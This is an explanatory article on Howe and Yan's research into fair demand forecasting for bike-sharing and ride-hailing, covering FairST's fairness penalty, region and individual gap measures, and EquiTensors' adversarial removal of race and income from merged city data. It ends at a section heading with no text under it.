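# Bill Howe and An Yan's research on fairness in urban and mobility data

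## Why can a forecast of bike or ride demand be unfair?

Bill Howe is an associate professor at the University of Washington's Information School and directs its Urbanalytics lab, which applies data science to cities. An Yan was his doctoral student. Between 2019 and 2021 they studied how differences of race, age, education and income in city data carry over into predictions about city life, especially about where people will want a shared bike or a ride. According to Yan, researchers who forecast urban activity rarely considered fairness, and those who studied fairness in machine learning tested their methods on cases such as loans, college admissions and advertising.

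The work began with an audit of who could reach Seattle's shared bikes, published in January 2019. Stephen Mooney, an epidemiologist, led the study, and Howe and Yan were among the co-authors. That November, *FairST* (Yan and Howe, 2019), a four-page paper, described a forecasting model whose training penalises predictions that differ between groups. *Fairness-Aware Demand Prediction for New Mobility* (Yan and Howe, 2020) gave a fuller version at AAAI, an AI conference; "new mobility" covers car-sharing, bike-sharing and ride-hailing. In 2021 the database conference SIGMOD accepted a paper on EquiTensors, a method that merges many city datasets into reusable features with race or income largely removed. Yan's doctoral dissertation, *Fairness-aware Spatio-temporal Prediction for Cities* (2021), brought the two methods together and discussed their weaknesses at length. Howe has since turned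 to what he calls the epistemological foundations of AI, and most of his recent papers concern language and vision-language models.

Howe's name for the wider subject is data equity. Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe, in *The Many Facets of Data Equity* (2021), use it for what results when the people who build data systems avoid compounding existing inequities or creating new ones. They divide it into four facets:

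- Representation equity concerns how well the record matches the world, especially for groups with a history of disadvantage.
- Feature equity concerns whether a dataset contains the variables, such as race or income, that an analyst needs to describe every group or to detect a disparity at all.
- Access equity concerns who can get at data and models.
- Outcome equity concerns what happens to people once a system is in use.

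Boston's StreetBump app, which used residents' phones to report potholes, illustrates the first. Better-off residents owned more smartphones and were more likely to install the app, so the data would have made roads in poor neighbourhoods look smoother than they were if the city had not sent its own crews to record potholes there. In the same paper, Howe and his co-authors call equity a much richer concept than a mathematical constraint can capture. He and Yan had by then already built such a constraint into their forecasting model.

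### What trip records leave out

Riders find a dockless bike through a phone app and leave it wherever they finish. Over a day, these trips shift the fleet, often downhill. Companies then move bikes by truck and van to areas of high demand, as *Data Science Team Examines Equitable Access to Dock-less Bikes in Seattle* (Keller, 2018) describes. Bike companies use demand estimates to choose those areas, and ride-hailing companies use them to direct drivers. A forecast therefore helps determine where the next bike or car will be.

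An operator needs a history of demand to build a forecast, but has only a history of trips. Yan and Howe counted pickups in Seattle and rides in Austin, Texas, and said that no ground truth exists for "true demand". Transport researchers call such a record censored. *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) distinguishes real demand from observed demand, which is the number of successful pickups, and warns that models relying on observed demand alone give biased predictions.

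Suppose that 100 people in a neighbourhood want a bike one morning, but only 40 bikes are available and each is used once. The operator's system records 40 trips. The other 60 people walk, catch a bus or stay at home, and do not appear in the record. If *D* people want a bike and *S* bikes are available, the system records the smaller number, min(*D*, *S*). A model fitted to mornings like this one will forecast 40 trips and look perfectly accurate, because the analyst checks it against the same record. The operator sends 40 bikes, and the next morning the system again records 40 trips.

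Yan describes how the shortage can also deepen, because residents who often find no bike may abandon the service. Suppose that after some months only 30 people still open the app. Trips fall to 30, the forecast falls too, and the operator moves ten bikes to a neighbourhood where they will earn more. Only 30 people now want a bike, because the shortage drove the others away. The trip record matches that demand, so a statistician who adjusted for streets without bikes would find nothing to correct, and the small supply would seem justified.

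This loop is a theoretical argument. Yan and Howe could not observe it because they trained and tested their models on fixed historical data, in which a forecast cannot change tomorrow's supply. Yan concedes in the dissertation that researchers do not yet understand well how to counter such effects.

Ride-hailing data can also miss demand. The Austin data include only completed rides, so they leave out cancelled requests. Yan cites studies in which drivers discriminated against African American riders, who waited longer and had more trips cancelled. The evidence is less settled than for bikes, because other studies Yan reviews found that service quality did not necessarily vary with the income or minority share of the pickup area.

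One response is to estimate the missing trips. *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* (2020) uses a statistical model that allows for demand above the recorded figure when supply has run out. *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (2023) describes a tool, designed with feedback from city planners in Providence, Rhode Island, that estimates how many would-be riders arrive at each place and hour and highlights areas of potential unmet demand. Providence also requires at least 5% of each operator's trips to occur in each of five designated regions. Yan and Howe instead adjusted the forecast itself. Any estimate built from trip records misses people without a smartphone or internet access, because they never appear in those records.

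### Accurate records of an unequal city

Better counting would not remove every bias. Yan borrows two terms from a list of six by the researchers Suresh and Guttag. *Measurement bias* arises when an analyst cannot observe the thing of interest and uses a poor substitute, such as pickups for demand or police reports for crime. Jagadish and colleagues explain that residents may call the police about a murder or a noisy party, but jaywalking and minor drug possession are recorded only when an officer sees them and decides to act. More patrols therefore lead to more recorded crime, and a department that assigns officers based on those records will send them back to the same streets.

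*Historical bias* can exist in data with no errors. Yan gives the example of a road network map, which may show every segment correctly and still reflect decades of decisions about where to build. Those decisions may not have favoured disadvantaged communities. House prices and traffic flows can reflect the same bias.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an operator could count all 100 people who wanted a bike, the measurement bias in the example would disappear. But the count might still be lower than in a richer district because the city never built bike lanes in the poorer one, and better counting can't fix that. Someone has to make a value judgement about what the forecast should look like in a city that had treated its districts alike.

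### Who could reach a bike in Seattle

Seattle's pilot began in July 2017 and put 10,000 dockless bikes on the streets, offering a test of whether they would spread more evenly than docked ones. In *Freedom from the station* (2019), Mooney, Hosford and colleagues combined census data on 93 neighbourhoods with records of where bikes stood, how long they stood idle and where operators moved them. No neighbourhood was consistently without bikes, but average availability ranged from 3 bikes a day to 341. In neighbourhoods with more bikes, the median share of college-educated residents was 75%, against 65% elsewhere, and median income was $83,202, against $71,296. Mooney and colleagues called these inequities modest and similar to earlier findings for docked systems. *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* (2026) reports that richer and more educated residents still tend to live nearer to docking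 stations.

They also found a strong correlation (*r* = 0.61) between the neighbourhoods operators moved bikes to and those with high demand. This is consistent with the feedback loop's step from recorded use to supply, but it does not establish the rest of the loop.

A preliminary analysis by Howe, Yan and Mooney, which Keller reported in October 2018, compared the population of service areas, defined as places within 200 metres of an available bike, with that of the whole city. Black residents made up 6.53% of the population in service areas and 8.62% of the city's. Households with incomes above $100,000 were also less common in service areas (33.01% against 40.45%), the opposite of what the neighbourhood medians suggest, and households without a car were nearly twice as common (32.41% against 16.93%). The researchers ran no significance tests on these differences, but the income gap changed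 direction with the method of comparison, even though the city and most of the team were the same. Anyone who wants to train a model to close the income gap therefore has to choose which version of it to use. Moving bikes by truck slightly widened most of the differences; the Black share of the population in areas that received repositioned bikes was 6.44%.

### Phone data from ten cities

Trip records from one pilot might be unusual. The best recent evidence on how evenly digital traces cover a population comes from phones, in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* by den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025). They used April 2019 GPS records from about 2 million smartphone users in the ten most populous US cities. They inferred each user's home from where the phone usually was at night, which placed users in about 10,000 census tracts. Earlier researchers had mostly examined whether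 a group appears in such data, but den Nijs and colleagues measured how much data it contributes, using the number of data points from each tract's median resident.

In New York, a fifth of users produced about 60% of the data. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In New York, the index was 0.54 for data points per user and 0.55 for the city's income. In Philadelphia, it was 0.60 for data points and 0.53 for income.

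A separate statistical model for each city then predicted a tract's data production from its demographics. The models explained from 37% of the variation in San Jose to 65% in San Antonio. High poverty and a high share of Black residents generally went with less data, but the amount varied widely by city. In tracts with many Black residents, the associated reduction relative to the city's median tract reached 16.4% in Los Angeles but only 1.4% in San Jose. Tracts with many graduates produced up to 7% less data in New York and up to 24.6% more in San Antonio.

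A model fitted in one city mostly did badly in another. Pooling nine cities to predict the tenth helped little, and for half the cities the pooled model performed considerably worse on the city left out than on the nine used to fit it. Den Nijs and colleagues therefore conjecture that a universal correction for mobility data is not feasible. Their data come from a single provider, and the demographics describe tracts rather than individual users, so the percentages are associations between places. The data also cover phone locations rather than bike trips, and Seattle is not among the ten cities. Even so, we can't assume that a correction that works on one city's records will work on another's until someone has tested it there.

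### Equal amounts or equal errors

Yan works with *group fairness*, which requires some measure to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Whether a forecast counts as fair therefore depends on the measure. One option is to require the forecast to predict the same demand per head for each group. This adapts what the fairness literature calls statistical parity, and FairST aims for it. The other option is to require equal errors, so that the forecast does not overestimate demand for one group and underestimate it for the other. This is closer to a criterion called equalized odds, and Yan uses error measures based on this idea to evaluate EquiTensors.

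In this example, neighbourhoods A and B have 1,000 residents each. A is mostly white and well supplied with bikes. B is mostly non-white and is the neighbourhood with 40 bikes from the earlier example. The errors in brackets are the forecast trips minus the recorded trips.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded trips | 100 | 40 |
| First forecast | 100 (0) | 40 (0) |
| Second forecast | 70 (−30) | 70 (+30) |

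The first forecast has equal errors but predicts different amounts for A and B. The second predicts the same amount for both, but it is 30 trips too low in A and 30 too high in B. A measure that ignores direction, such as mean absolute error, would not show this difference, since both errors have size 30. No forecast can have both equal amounts and equal errors when the records differ, because the difference between the two errors always equals the difference between the two predictions minus the difference between the two records. Here the records differ by 60 trips, so equal predictions produce errors that differ by 60.

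The first forecast appeared to have no errors, but if 100 people in each neighbourhood wanted a bike, including those who found none, it is 60 short in B. The second is 30 short in both neighbourhoods, so it satisfies both requirements. Equal amounts look right here because the example assumes equal underlying demand. Yan and Howe acknowledge that they need a similar assumption. Their definition attributes differences in demand between groups to unequal access, advertising, technology or other factors that reflect inequity in society.

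The assumption can be wrong. Yan cautions that a gap in demand does not necessarily come from discrimination by operators, because riders' needs and existing transport facilities also affect demand. Suppose B has steep hills or a good train line, and only 40 of its residents want a bike. Following the second forecast would then leave 30 bikes idle in B and 30 people in A without one. The trip records would show 40 trips in B in both situations.

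## How does FairST even out predicted demand, and at what cost?

Yan and Howe designed FairST to make forecasts like the second one in the example above, with the same predicted demand per head for each group. They left the trip records alone and changed what the model minimises in training:

$$L = \text{MAE} + \lambda \times \text{fairness penalty}$$

MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded trip counts. The penalty grows with the gap in predicted demand between groups, and λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the model gives up to close that gap. When λ is zero, FairST is an ordinary forecasting model.

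### From a map to a forecast

Yan and Howe divided Seattle into 1 km squares and Austin into 2 km squares, then counted the trips that began in each square every hour. They liken the result to a video in which each hour is a frame, each square is a pixel, and the trip count is the pixel's value. FairST uses the last 168 frames, or one week, to predict the next frame.

It has three branches, all of them convolutional networks, which slide small filters over data to detect local patterns:

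- The branch for space and time takes the past week's trips. Each filter covers three cells by three cells by three hours, so it can detect a cluster of pickups that spreads to the next cell an hour later.
- The branch for space only takes fixed features, such as bike lanes and steep slopes in Seattle, or roads and points of interest in Austin.
- The branch for time only takes the city's hourly temperature, air pressure and precipitation. Its output is a single number, which the model copies to every cell.

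Further layers merge the three outputs into one map of predicted trips. With separate branches, the model doesn't have to store the same rainfall for every cell or the same hill data for every hour. Adding the external data lowered the MAE from 0.408 trips per cell per hour with the first branch alone to 0.382 with the full model without a penalty in Seattle, and from 0.532 to 0.472 in Austin.

### Two measures of the gap

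The region-based fairness gap (RFG) requires someone to label each cell as advantaged ($G^+$) or disadvantaged ($G^-$). If $\hat{y}_i$ is the average number of trips predicted per hour in cell $i$, and $p_i$ is the cell's share of the city's population, then

$$\text{RFG} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G^+} \hat{y}_i}{\sum_{i \in G^+} p_i} - \frac{\sum_{i \in G^-} \hat{y}_i}{\sum_{i \in G^-} p_i}$$

The individual-based fairness gap (IFG) needs no labels. It splits each cell's trips between the groups according to their shares of its residents, $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$:

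$$\text{IFG} = \frac{\sum_i \hat{y}_i w_i^+}{\sum_i p_i w_i^+} - \frac{\sum_i \hat{y}_i w_i^-}{\sum_i p_i w_i^-}$$

Because $p_i$ is a share of the population, both gaps are in hourly trips for the whole city. Each is the difference between the city's trips if everyone rode at the advantaged group's rate and its trips if everyone rode at the other group's rate.

In a hypothetical city with two cells, cell A is labelled advantaged and has 60% of the population and 60 predicted trips. Cell B is labelled disadvantaged and has 40% of the population and 20 predicted trips. The RFG is 60/0.6 − 20/0.4 = 50. If the advantaged group makes up 80% of A's residents and 30% of B's, it is 60% of the city's population and its share of the trips is 48 + 6 = 54, a rate of 54/0.6 = 90. The other group gets 26 trips for 40% of the population, a rate of 26/0.4 = 65. The IFG is 90 − 65 = 25, half the RFG, because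 some members of each group live in the other group's cell.

The IFG can also be written as a covariance, weighted by population, between a cell's predicted trips per head and its advantaged share:

$$\text{IFG} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y}_i/p_i,\; w_i^+)}{W(1-W)}$$

Here $W$ is the advantaged group's share of the city's population. The gap is positive when predicted demand per person tends to rise with the share of advantaged residents.

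In training, the penalty is the absolute value of either gap in a given hour, divided by all trips recorded in that hour. To handle several sensitive attributes, Yan and Howe add up the penalties for each one.

Both measures divide the trips that start in a cell by the people who live there. A commuter who unlocks a bike outside a downtown office therefore counts towards the demand of downtown residents. Both measures can also shrink without any change in how the model distributes demand. Halving every prediction halves both gaps, and predicting no trips reduces them to zero.

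### Results in Seattle and Austin

The Seattle data came from one dockless bike operator and covered more than 1.6 million trips between October 2017 and October 2018, or about 170 an hour. The Austin data covered more than 1.4 million rides with RideAustin, a non-profit ride-hailing service, between August 2016 and April 2017. Yan and Howe tested the model on the last two months of the Seattle data and the last six weeks of the Austin data. The table shows their results for race, and its last row shows a stronger setting that Yan added in the dissertation.

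| City | Forecast | MAE | RFG | IFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Recorded trips | – | 80.12 | 59.74 |
| | First branch only | 0.532 | 62.00 | 48.71 |
| | FairST, no penalty | 0.472 | 76.34 | 54.27 |
| | Region penalty, λ = 0.8 | 0.524 | 0.35 | 32.44 |
| | Individual penalty, λ = 1.2 | 0.515 | −27.40 | 9.47 |
| Seattle | Recorded trips | – | 112.57 | 38.97 |
| | First branch only | 0.408 | 100.88 | 31.92 |
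| | FairST, no penalty | 0.382 | 83.13 | 25.07 |
| | Region penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.404 | 10.63 | 3.36 |
| | Region penalty, λ = 0.9 | 0.440 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

Each penalty closed the gap it targeted. In Austin, however, the region penalty removed almost all of the RFG but left an IFG of 32.44. The whiter cells as a group then had nearly the same predicted demand per head as the other cells, so the remaining gap must come from within the two groups, where predicted demand still tended to rise with the white share. The individual penalty offset this pattern by making predictions for the whiter group lower than those for the other group, which made the RFG negative. Each Austin forecast could therefore be called fair by one measure and unfair by the other. In Seattle the choice of penalty mattered less, because a strong region penalty brought both gaps close to zero.

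FairST lost more accuracy when the penalty covered race, age and education together. In Seattle, the strongest region setting cut the race RFG from 83.1 to 8.7 and the age RFG from 147.4 to 14.2, but MAE rose from 0.382 to 0.460. A forecast that repeats the past average for the same hour and weekday had an MAE of 0.484, so the penalty removed about three quarters of FairST's advantage over that simple method.

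Yan and Howe say that FairST closes more than 80% of the gap for one attribute and is still more accurate than state-of-the-art models that ignore fairness. This is true of the models they chose for comparison: ConvLSTM, a network from 2015, and the 3D CNN, which is FairST's first branch without the external data. But every penalty strong enough to close 80% of the gap made FairST less accurate than the same model without a penalty. Weather and street data had improved the forecast, and the penalty cancelled part or all of that improvement.

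Weak penalties did not seem to reduce accuracy. In Seattle, an individual penalty with λ at 0.2 cut the IFG from 25.1 to 15.3, while MAE fell slightly from 0.382 to 0.379. Yan suggests that the penalty also helps prevent overfitting. The change in MAE is tiny, though, and the tables give only one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs.

These errors measure the forecast's distance from the recorded trips, which Yan and Howe consider biased. The rise in MAE therefore shows how much further the penalty moved the forecast from those records, but nobody can tell from these data how much of that movement was an error.

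Yan and Howe also report that every model without a penalty amplified inequality on at least one measure. Without a penalty, FairST predicted smaller gaps than the records showed for race, age and education, on both RFG and IFG. But the rank correlation between a cell's demand and its white share rose from 0.02 in the records to 0.17 in the forecast. The gaps may have shrunk partly because predictions were lower overall, since minimising MAE pushes predictions towards the median, which is usually below the mean when many hours have no trips. Yan and Howe do not report total predicted trips, so the size of this effect is unknown. Their maps of one September afternoon do show demand shifting between places, with the penalised forecasts having more trips in the south of Seattle, where disadvantaged residents are concentrated, and fewer in the wealthy northwest.

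### Should the gap be zero?

Yan and Howe draw on vertical equity, the principle in transport planning that policy should favour disadvantaged groups to make up for existing inequality. Their case is strongest where access is unequal, as in Manhattan. According to *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, the richest fifth of neighbourhoods there has 22.8 bike stations per 10,000 residents and the poorest fifth has 6.3. With so few stations, low ridership in the poorest areas is weak evidence of low interest.

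However, vertical equity does not necessarily require a gap of zero, since it could justify giving more bikes per head to people without cars. FairST penalises a surplus for the disadvantaged group as heavily as a shortfall, so it enforces equality even where a planner might want to favour one group.

The premise is harder to defend for age than for race. The largest gap recorded in Seattle, 160 trips an hour, was between cells with more residents under 65 and cells with fewer. Yan and Howe gave age the same weight as race and education, so the model is designed to remove the whole difference. Some older people surely lack access or have never seen an advertisement for the service, but many may not want to cycle up Seattle's hills.

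Yan's dissertation is more cautious than the conference paper. Yan warns that riders' needs are one cause of the gaps but does not examine how much each cause contributes. Yan also acknowledges an implicit assumption that operators act on the forecasts and that closing a predicted gap serves equity in practice.

Zhang, Ke and Zhao (2023), in *Enhancing Fairness in AI-based Travel Demand Forecasting Models*, reject the idea of evening out predicted demand. They cite research in which richer people use ride-hailing more, and argue that this difference may exist before any algorithm is involved. They would keep the difference and equalise percentage errors instead. They used data on 45 million Chicago rides and added a penalty for any correlation between a census tract's percentage error and its demographics. In one network, the average error had been 10 percentage points higher in the less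 white tracts. A small penalty reduced this gap to less than half a percentage point, while a standard measure of overall error rose by 0.7%.

That is a much smaller loss of accuracy than FairST's, but Zhang and colleagues achieved a different kind of fairness. They also measured errors against recorded trips, so a forecast that reproduces low ridership caused by a shortage can pass their test. Richer people ride more, but trip records cannot show whether this reflects what people want or the price and supply of cars. An operator could learn more by placing extra bikes in a low-demand area for several months and seeing whether trips increase. Until someone runs such a trial, a gap of zero is better understood as a policy target than as an estimate of what people want.

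### Labels and boundaries

Even people who accept the target can disagree about how far a city is from it. Yan and Howe labelled cells by comparing them with the city average. Seattle was 65.74% white, so a cell with 66% white residents counted as white and a cell with 65% counted as non-white, although both were about two-thirds white.

A made-up city shows how much the rule can matter.

| Cell | Share of population | White residents | Predicted trips |
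|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 8 |
| South | 40% | 45% | 16 |

This city is 62% white, so the city-average rule groups Middle with South, and the RFG is 100 − 40 = 60. Yan and Howe also suggest labelling a cell by its largest group. That rule groups Middle with North, and the RFG falls to 80 − 40 = 40 even though the forecast is the same. Yan and Howe warn that any threshold hides the minority within a cell, which is one reason to prefer the IFG.

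The IFG still depends on where the cell boundaries lie. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe what geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem, in which the same data can give different results when an analyst redraws or enlarges the zones. They recommend testing fairness under several plausible maps. Yan and Howe used one grid per city, and chose squares because convolutional networks need them.

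### Later models

In *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model without demographic data, which privacy rules may make unavailable. They used graph networks, which share information between neighbouring zones and can therefore make the same mistake across a whole district. Their method uses the errors from each round of training to adjust the links between zones, and penalises clusters of similar errors.

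Zhuang and colleagues tested 12 variants on Chicago ride-hailing data from late 2019. An index of how strongly errors tracked the Black and white shares of the population fell in all 12, by 47% on average. Mean absolute error rose by 7% on average, with results ranging from a 7% fall to a rise of about a third. The method probably benefits from Chicago's segregation, because spreading errors evenly over the map also spreads them across racial groups when those groups live in different places. The researchers aim for horizontal equity, or similar treatment for everyone, and leave recorded differences in demand as they are.

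*Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* introduced FairGIN in August 2026, which applies Yan and Howe's aim of equal demand per head to new bike stations. These stations have no trip history, so in each round of training FairGIN hides the history of 15% of existing stations and learns to predict their demand from their surroundings. Its fairness penalty compares stations in census tracts above the city's median income with those in tracts below it. The results below are for new stations. STGCN is a standard graph network, and KITS is a model built for new locations that has no fairness penalty.

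| | New York MAE | New York RFG | New York IFG | Seattle MAE | Seattle RFG | Seattle IFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 3.81 | 2.28 | 1.87 | 3.12 | 1.93 | 1.62 |
| STGCN with FairST's penalty | 3.73 | 1.71 | 1.42 | 3.06 | 1.38 | 1.16 |
| KITS | 2.65 | 2.02 | 1.68 | 2.19 | 1.71 | 1.44 |
| FairGIN | 2.23 | 1.14 | 0.89 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

FairST's penalty still reduced the RFG on a different network, but by only 25% in New York and 28% in Seattle, far less than in the original experiments. FairGIN did better on every measure. The effect of FairGIN's own penalty on accuracy is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. In one passage, MAE rises by 2.2% when the researchers remove the penalty, and in another, it rises by 2.2% when they add it. The paper also describes both bike systems as docked, although the Seattle trips came from dockless bikes, and does not explain how free-floating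 pickups became 247 stations.

Nor are the gaps quite the ones that Yan and Howe defined. FairGIN's IFG averages the stations' rates per head using each group's share of residents, and ignores how many residents there are:

$$\text{IFG}_{\text{FairGIN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^+ \hat{y}_i/p_i}{\sum_i w_i^+} - \frac{\sum_i w_i^- \hat{y}_i/p_i}{\sum_i w_i^-}$$

In the two-cell example, this gives 25.3 instead of 25. If cell A had 90% of the population and the rates per head stayed the same, the original IFG would fall to 12 and FairGIN's would remain 25.3. The published IFG figures are therefore not comparable across the two papers. FairGIN's training penalty also gives every station equal weight, like the "equal means" penalty that Yan and Howe had tested and found to have no clear effect on either gap.

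Narrowing the gaps in predicted demand did not make errors equal across groups. Among 16 new stations in a smaller New York test, mean absolute error was 0.34 in the high-income group and 1.11 in the low-income group. Much of the difference came from five stations that had no income data and were placed in the low-income group.

A simulated expansion shows that a fairer forecast may change little on its own. Low-income areas had 52% of the candidate sites in New York, but only 20% of the ten sites with the highest predicted demand. FairGIN raised that share to 60% by adding a fixed bonus to the score of every low-income site after making the forecast. The size of the bonus is a policy choice, and a city could add such a bonus to any forecast.

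## How do EquiTensors merge city data while hiding race or income?

Only someone who controls a model's training can use FairST. A city agency that publishes a map of house prices cannot add a fairness penalty to the models other people train on it, which might be used to place bikes or direct police patrols. *EquiTensors* (Yan and Howe, 2021) therefore applies the correction to the data instead of the model.

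Howe and Yan propose that an agency, or what Yan calls a trusted data broker, merge many datasets into one representation, remove most traces of a sensitive attribute, and release the result for others to build on. UW DataLab's *EquiTensors*, the project's web page, compares this to pre-trained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that language researchers compute once for each word and reuse in many programs. In Government Technology's *Project Aims to Better Use Municipal Open Data, Boost Equity*, Howe says that most open data is severely underused, partly because its reliability and structure vary so much. Developers with an EquiTensor would not have to clean hundreds of datasets or guess which ones will help. An agency could also include data too private to publish, although Howe says the current version offers no strong privacy guarantee.

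The project page suggests periodic releases, which would suit research and planning. But a company forecasting bike trips for the next hour needs features that reflect today's rain, so the agency would have to process new data as it arrived.

### From 23 datasets to five channels

The Seattle EquiTensor draws on 23 datasets for February 2014 to May 2019. Four vary only over time: temperature, precipitation, air pressure and air quality. Sixteen vary only over space, including house prices, bike lanes, steep slopes and transit stops. Building permits, traffic collisions and 911 calls vary over both. Yan and Howe processed them in five steps:

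1. They put every dataset on one grid of 32 by 20 cells, each 1 km across, with hourly values for anything that changes over time. They counted points such as restaurants in each cell, and divided figures for whole districts according to area. They filled gaps with local averages and scaled all values to between 0 and 1.
2. They cut the data into 24-hour samples and set 15% of the values, chosen at random, to −1. The network has to restore the originals, so it cannot simply copy its input.
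3. Each dataset has its own small convolutional encoder, which reduces it to a single feature.
4. The model copies the weather features to every cell and the fixed map features to every hour, stacks all 23, and compresses the stack into five channels.
5. A separate decoder for each dataset tries to rebuild it from those five channels. Training minimises the sum of the 23 mean absolute errors.

Researchers call this kind of network a denoising autoencoder. It has to represent 23 datasets with only five channels, so it must exploit overlaps between them, such as shops and transit stops that cluster along the same streets. The finished EquiTensor holds five numbers for each of 640 cells in each of 45,960 hours, or about 147 million numbers. None of the channels corresponds to anything as simple as "rain" or "traffic", and Yan concedes that they are harder to interpret than features an analyst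 picks by hand.

The grid also loses information, such as a highway's direction and junctions when a cell records only how much road it contains. And the method assumes that every dataset covers the whole city. Howe, Brown and colleagues later acknowledged in *Integrative Urban AI to Expand Coverage, Access, and Equity of Urban Data* that one neighbourhood may lack a variable recorded everywhere else. They tried filling such gaps in New York taxi data with a technique for repairing damaged images, but had not yet compared it rigorously with simpler methods.

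### Keeping easy datasets from dominating

The temperature is the same in all 640 cells, and a hill is the same in every hour, so the network learns such data easily. Its progress on collisions and building permits soon stalled. To correct this, Yan and Howe multiply each dataset's error by a weight that they update after every pass through the training data:

$$w_i = n\,\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}, \qquad r_i = \frac{L_i/L_i^{\text{opt}}}{\text{average of } L_j/L_j^{\text{opt}}}$$

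Here $n$ is the number of datasets and $L_i$ is the current error on dataset $i$. $L_i^{\text{opt}}$ is the error of an autoencoder trained on that dataset alone, which stands in for the lowest possible error.

Suppose there are only two datasets. The error on house prices is 0.04, the same as when a network learns them alone, so the ratio is 1. The error on collisions is 0.03, but a network that learns them alone gets 0.01, so the ratio is 3. Dividing each ratio by their average, 2, gives an $r$ of 0.5 for house prices and 1.5 for collisions. With α at 3, the value Yan and Howe chose, the weights are 0.83 and 1.17. Collisions get more weight despite their smaller error because their ratio is higher. A larger α would bring both weights closer to 1.

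Adaptive weighting cut the total reconstruction error from 0.217 to 0.063 but hardly changed later predictions, so an agency can't judge from reconstruction error alone whether a new release will help its users. Yan suggests that most of the gain may have come from datasets that don't help with the tasks tested. Yan also had the network first merge datasets of the same type, such as those that vary only over time. This lowered the error to 0.062, while merging datasets in random groups raised it slightly, to 0.226. Yan did not report whether the better grouping improved any forecast.

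### Accuracy on four tasks

Yan and Howe tested the features on four forecasts: shared-bike pickups, crime reports, fire department dispatches, and the number of bikes crossing Seattle's Fremont Bridge. The oracle model received three to nine external datasets, chosen by hand for each task. Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older method that compresses data by adding variables together in fixed proportions. None of the representations in this table hides race or income.

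| MAE | Bike pickups | Crime reports | Fire dispatches | Bridge count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No external data | 0.408 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 12.057 |
| PCA | 0.402 | 0.121 | 0.124 | 11.099 |
| One encoder for all datasets | 0.390 | 0.119 | 0.123 | 11.266 |
| Core model | 0.385 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 11.050 |
| Core model with adaptive weighting | 0.387 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 11.049 |
| Oracle model | 0.382 | 0.111 | 0.110 | 10.983 |

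The core model achieved between 88% and 94% of the oracle's improvement on every task, although nobody had chosen its data with those tasks in mind. This is good evidence that one set of features can serve several users in the same city. The model's advantage over PCA depends on the task. PCA achieved 23% of the oracle's improvement for bike pickups but 89% for the bridge count, where the oracle uses only weather data.

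With adaptive weighting, the merged features did better on crime reports than the oracle networks, which use hand-picked data. The oracle networks are therefore a sensible benchmark but not an upper limit on performance, though Yan and Howe describe them as the "best possible".

### Two ways to hide a map

The sensitive attribute in an EquiTensor is a map, such as the percentage of white residents in each cell or the percentage of households with incomes of at least $100,000. House prices, bus routes and 911 calls contain some information about this attribute. Yan and Howe use two techniques to keep that information out of the representation.

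EquiTensors use an adversary, a small convolutional network trained to reconstruct the map of race or income from the representation. Training alternates between two steps for each batch of data. First, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder and decoders change to reduce reconstruction error and increase the adversary's error. Then the encoder and decoders stay fixed while the adversary improves. The encoder therefore has to keep removing the information that the adversary has most recently learned to use.

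The decoders cannot rebuild house prices without information about roughly where the rich live. The representation therefore has to contain that information, but the adversary penalises the representation for this. The second device eases the conflict by giving the decoders the true map directly.

Suppose the scaled house price is 0.9 in a rich cell and 0.5 in a poor one. A decoder given only the income map would estimate 0.8 and 0.4. The representation then only has to supply the missing 0.1, which is the same in both cells. Anyone who downloads the EquiTensor gets the 0.1 but not the map, so they can't tell from the EquiTensor which cell is rich.

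The joint loss combines both devices:

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\text{Dec}(Z_i, S)_j - x_{ij}\right| + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|A(Z_i) - S\right|\right)$$

There are $m$ samples and $n$ datasets. $x_{ij}$ is the original data, $Z_i$ is the encoder's representation of the corrupted copy, $S$ is the sensitive map, and $A(Z_i)$ is the adversary's reconstruction of $S$. When λ is 2, raising the adversary's error by 0.01 offsets up to 0.02 more reconstruction error during training.

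To measure concealment, Yan and Howe trained a new detector on each finished representation. Without any hiding, the detector's average error was 0.001 for both race and income. The table shows its error after hiding, where a higher error means better concealment.

| λ | Race, adversary only | Race, both devices | Income, adversary only | Income, both devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
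| 1.0 | 0.029 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| 2.0 | 0.076 | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Giving the decoders the map helped most when λ was small. At λ = 2 it still made race much harder to detect but made no difference for income. At that setting, the detector did almost as badly as it did on random noise. Adaptive weighting made race easier to detect, reducing the detector's error at λ = 2 from 0.129 to 0.094.

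Hiding race or income noticeably reduced accuracy in one of the two forecasts that Yan and Howe checked. With income hidden at λ = 2, the average error for bike pickups rose from 0.385 to 0.394, which erased about two fifths of the benefit from the external data. With race hidden, the error for crime reports barely changed, from 0.111 to 0.112.

### What does a failed detector prove?

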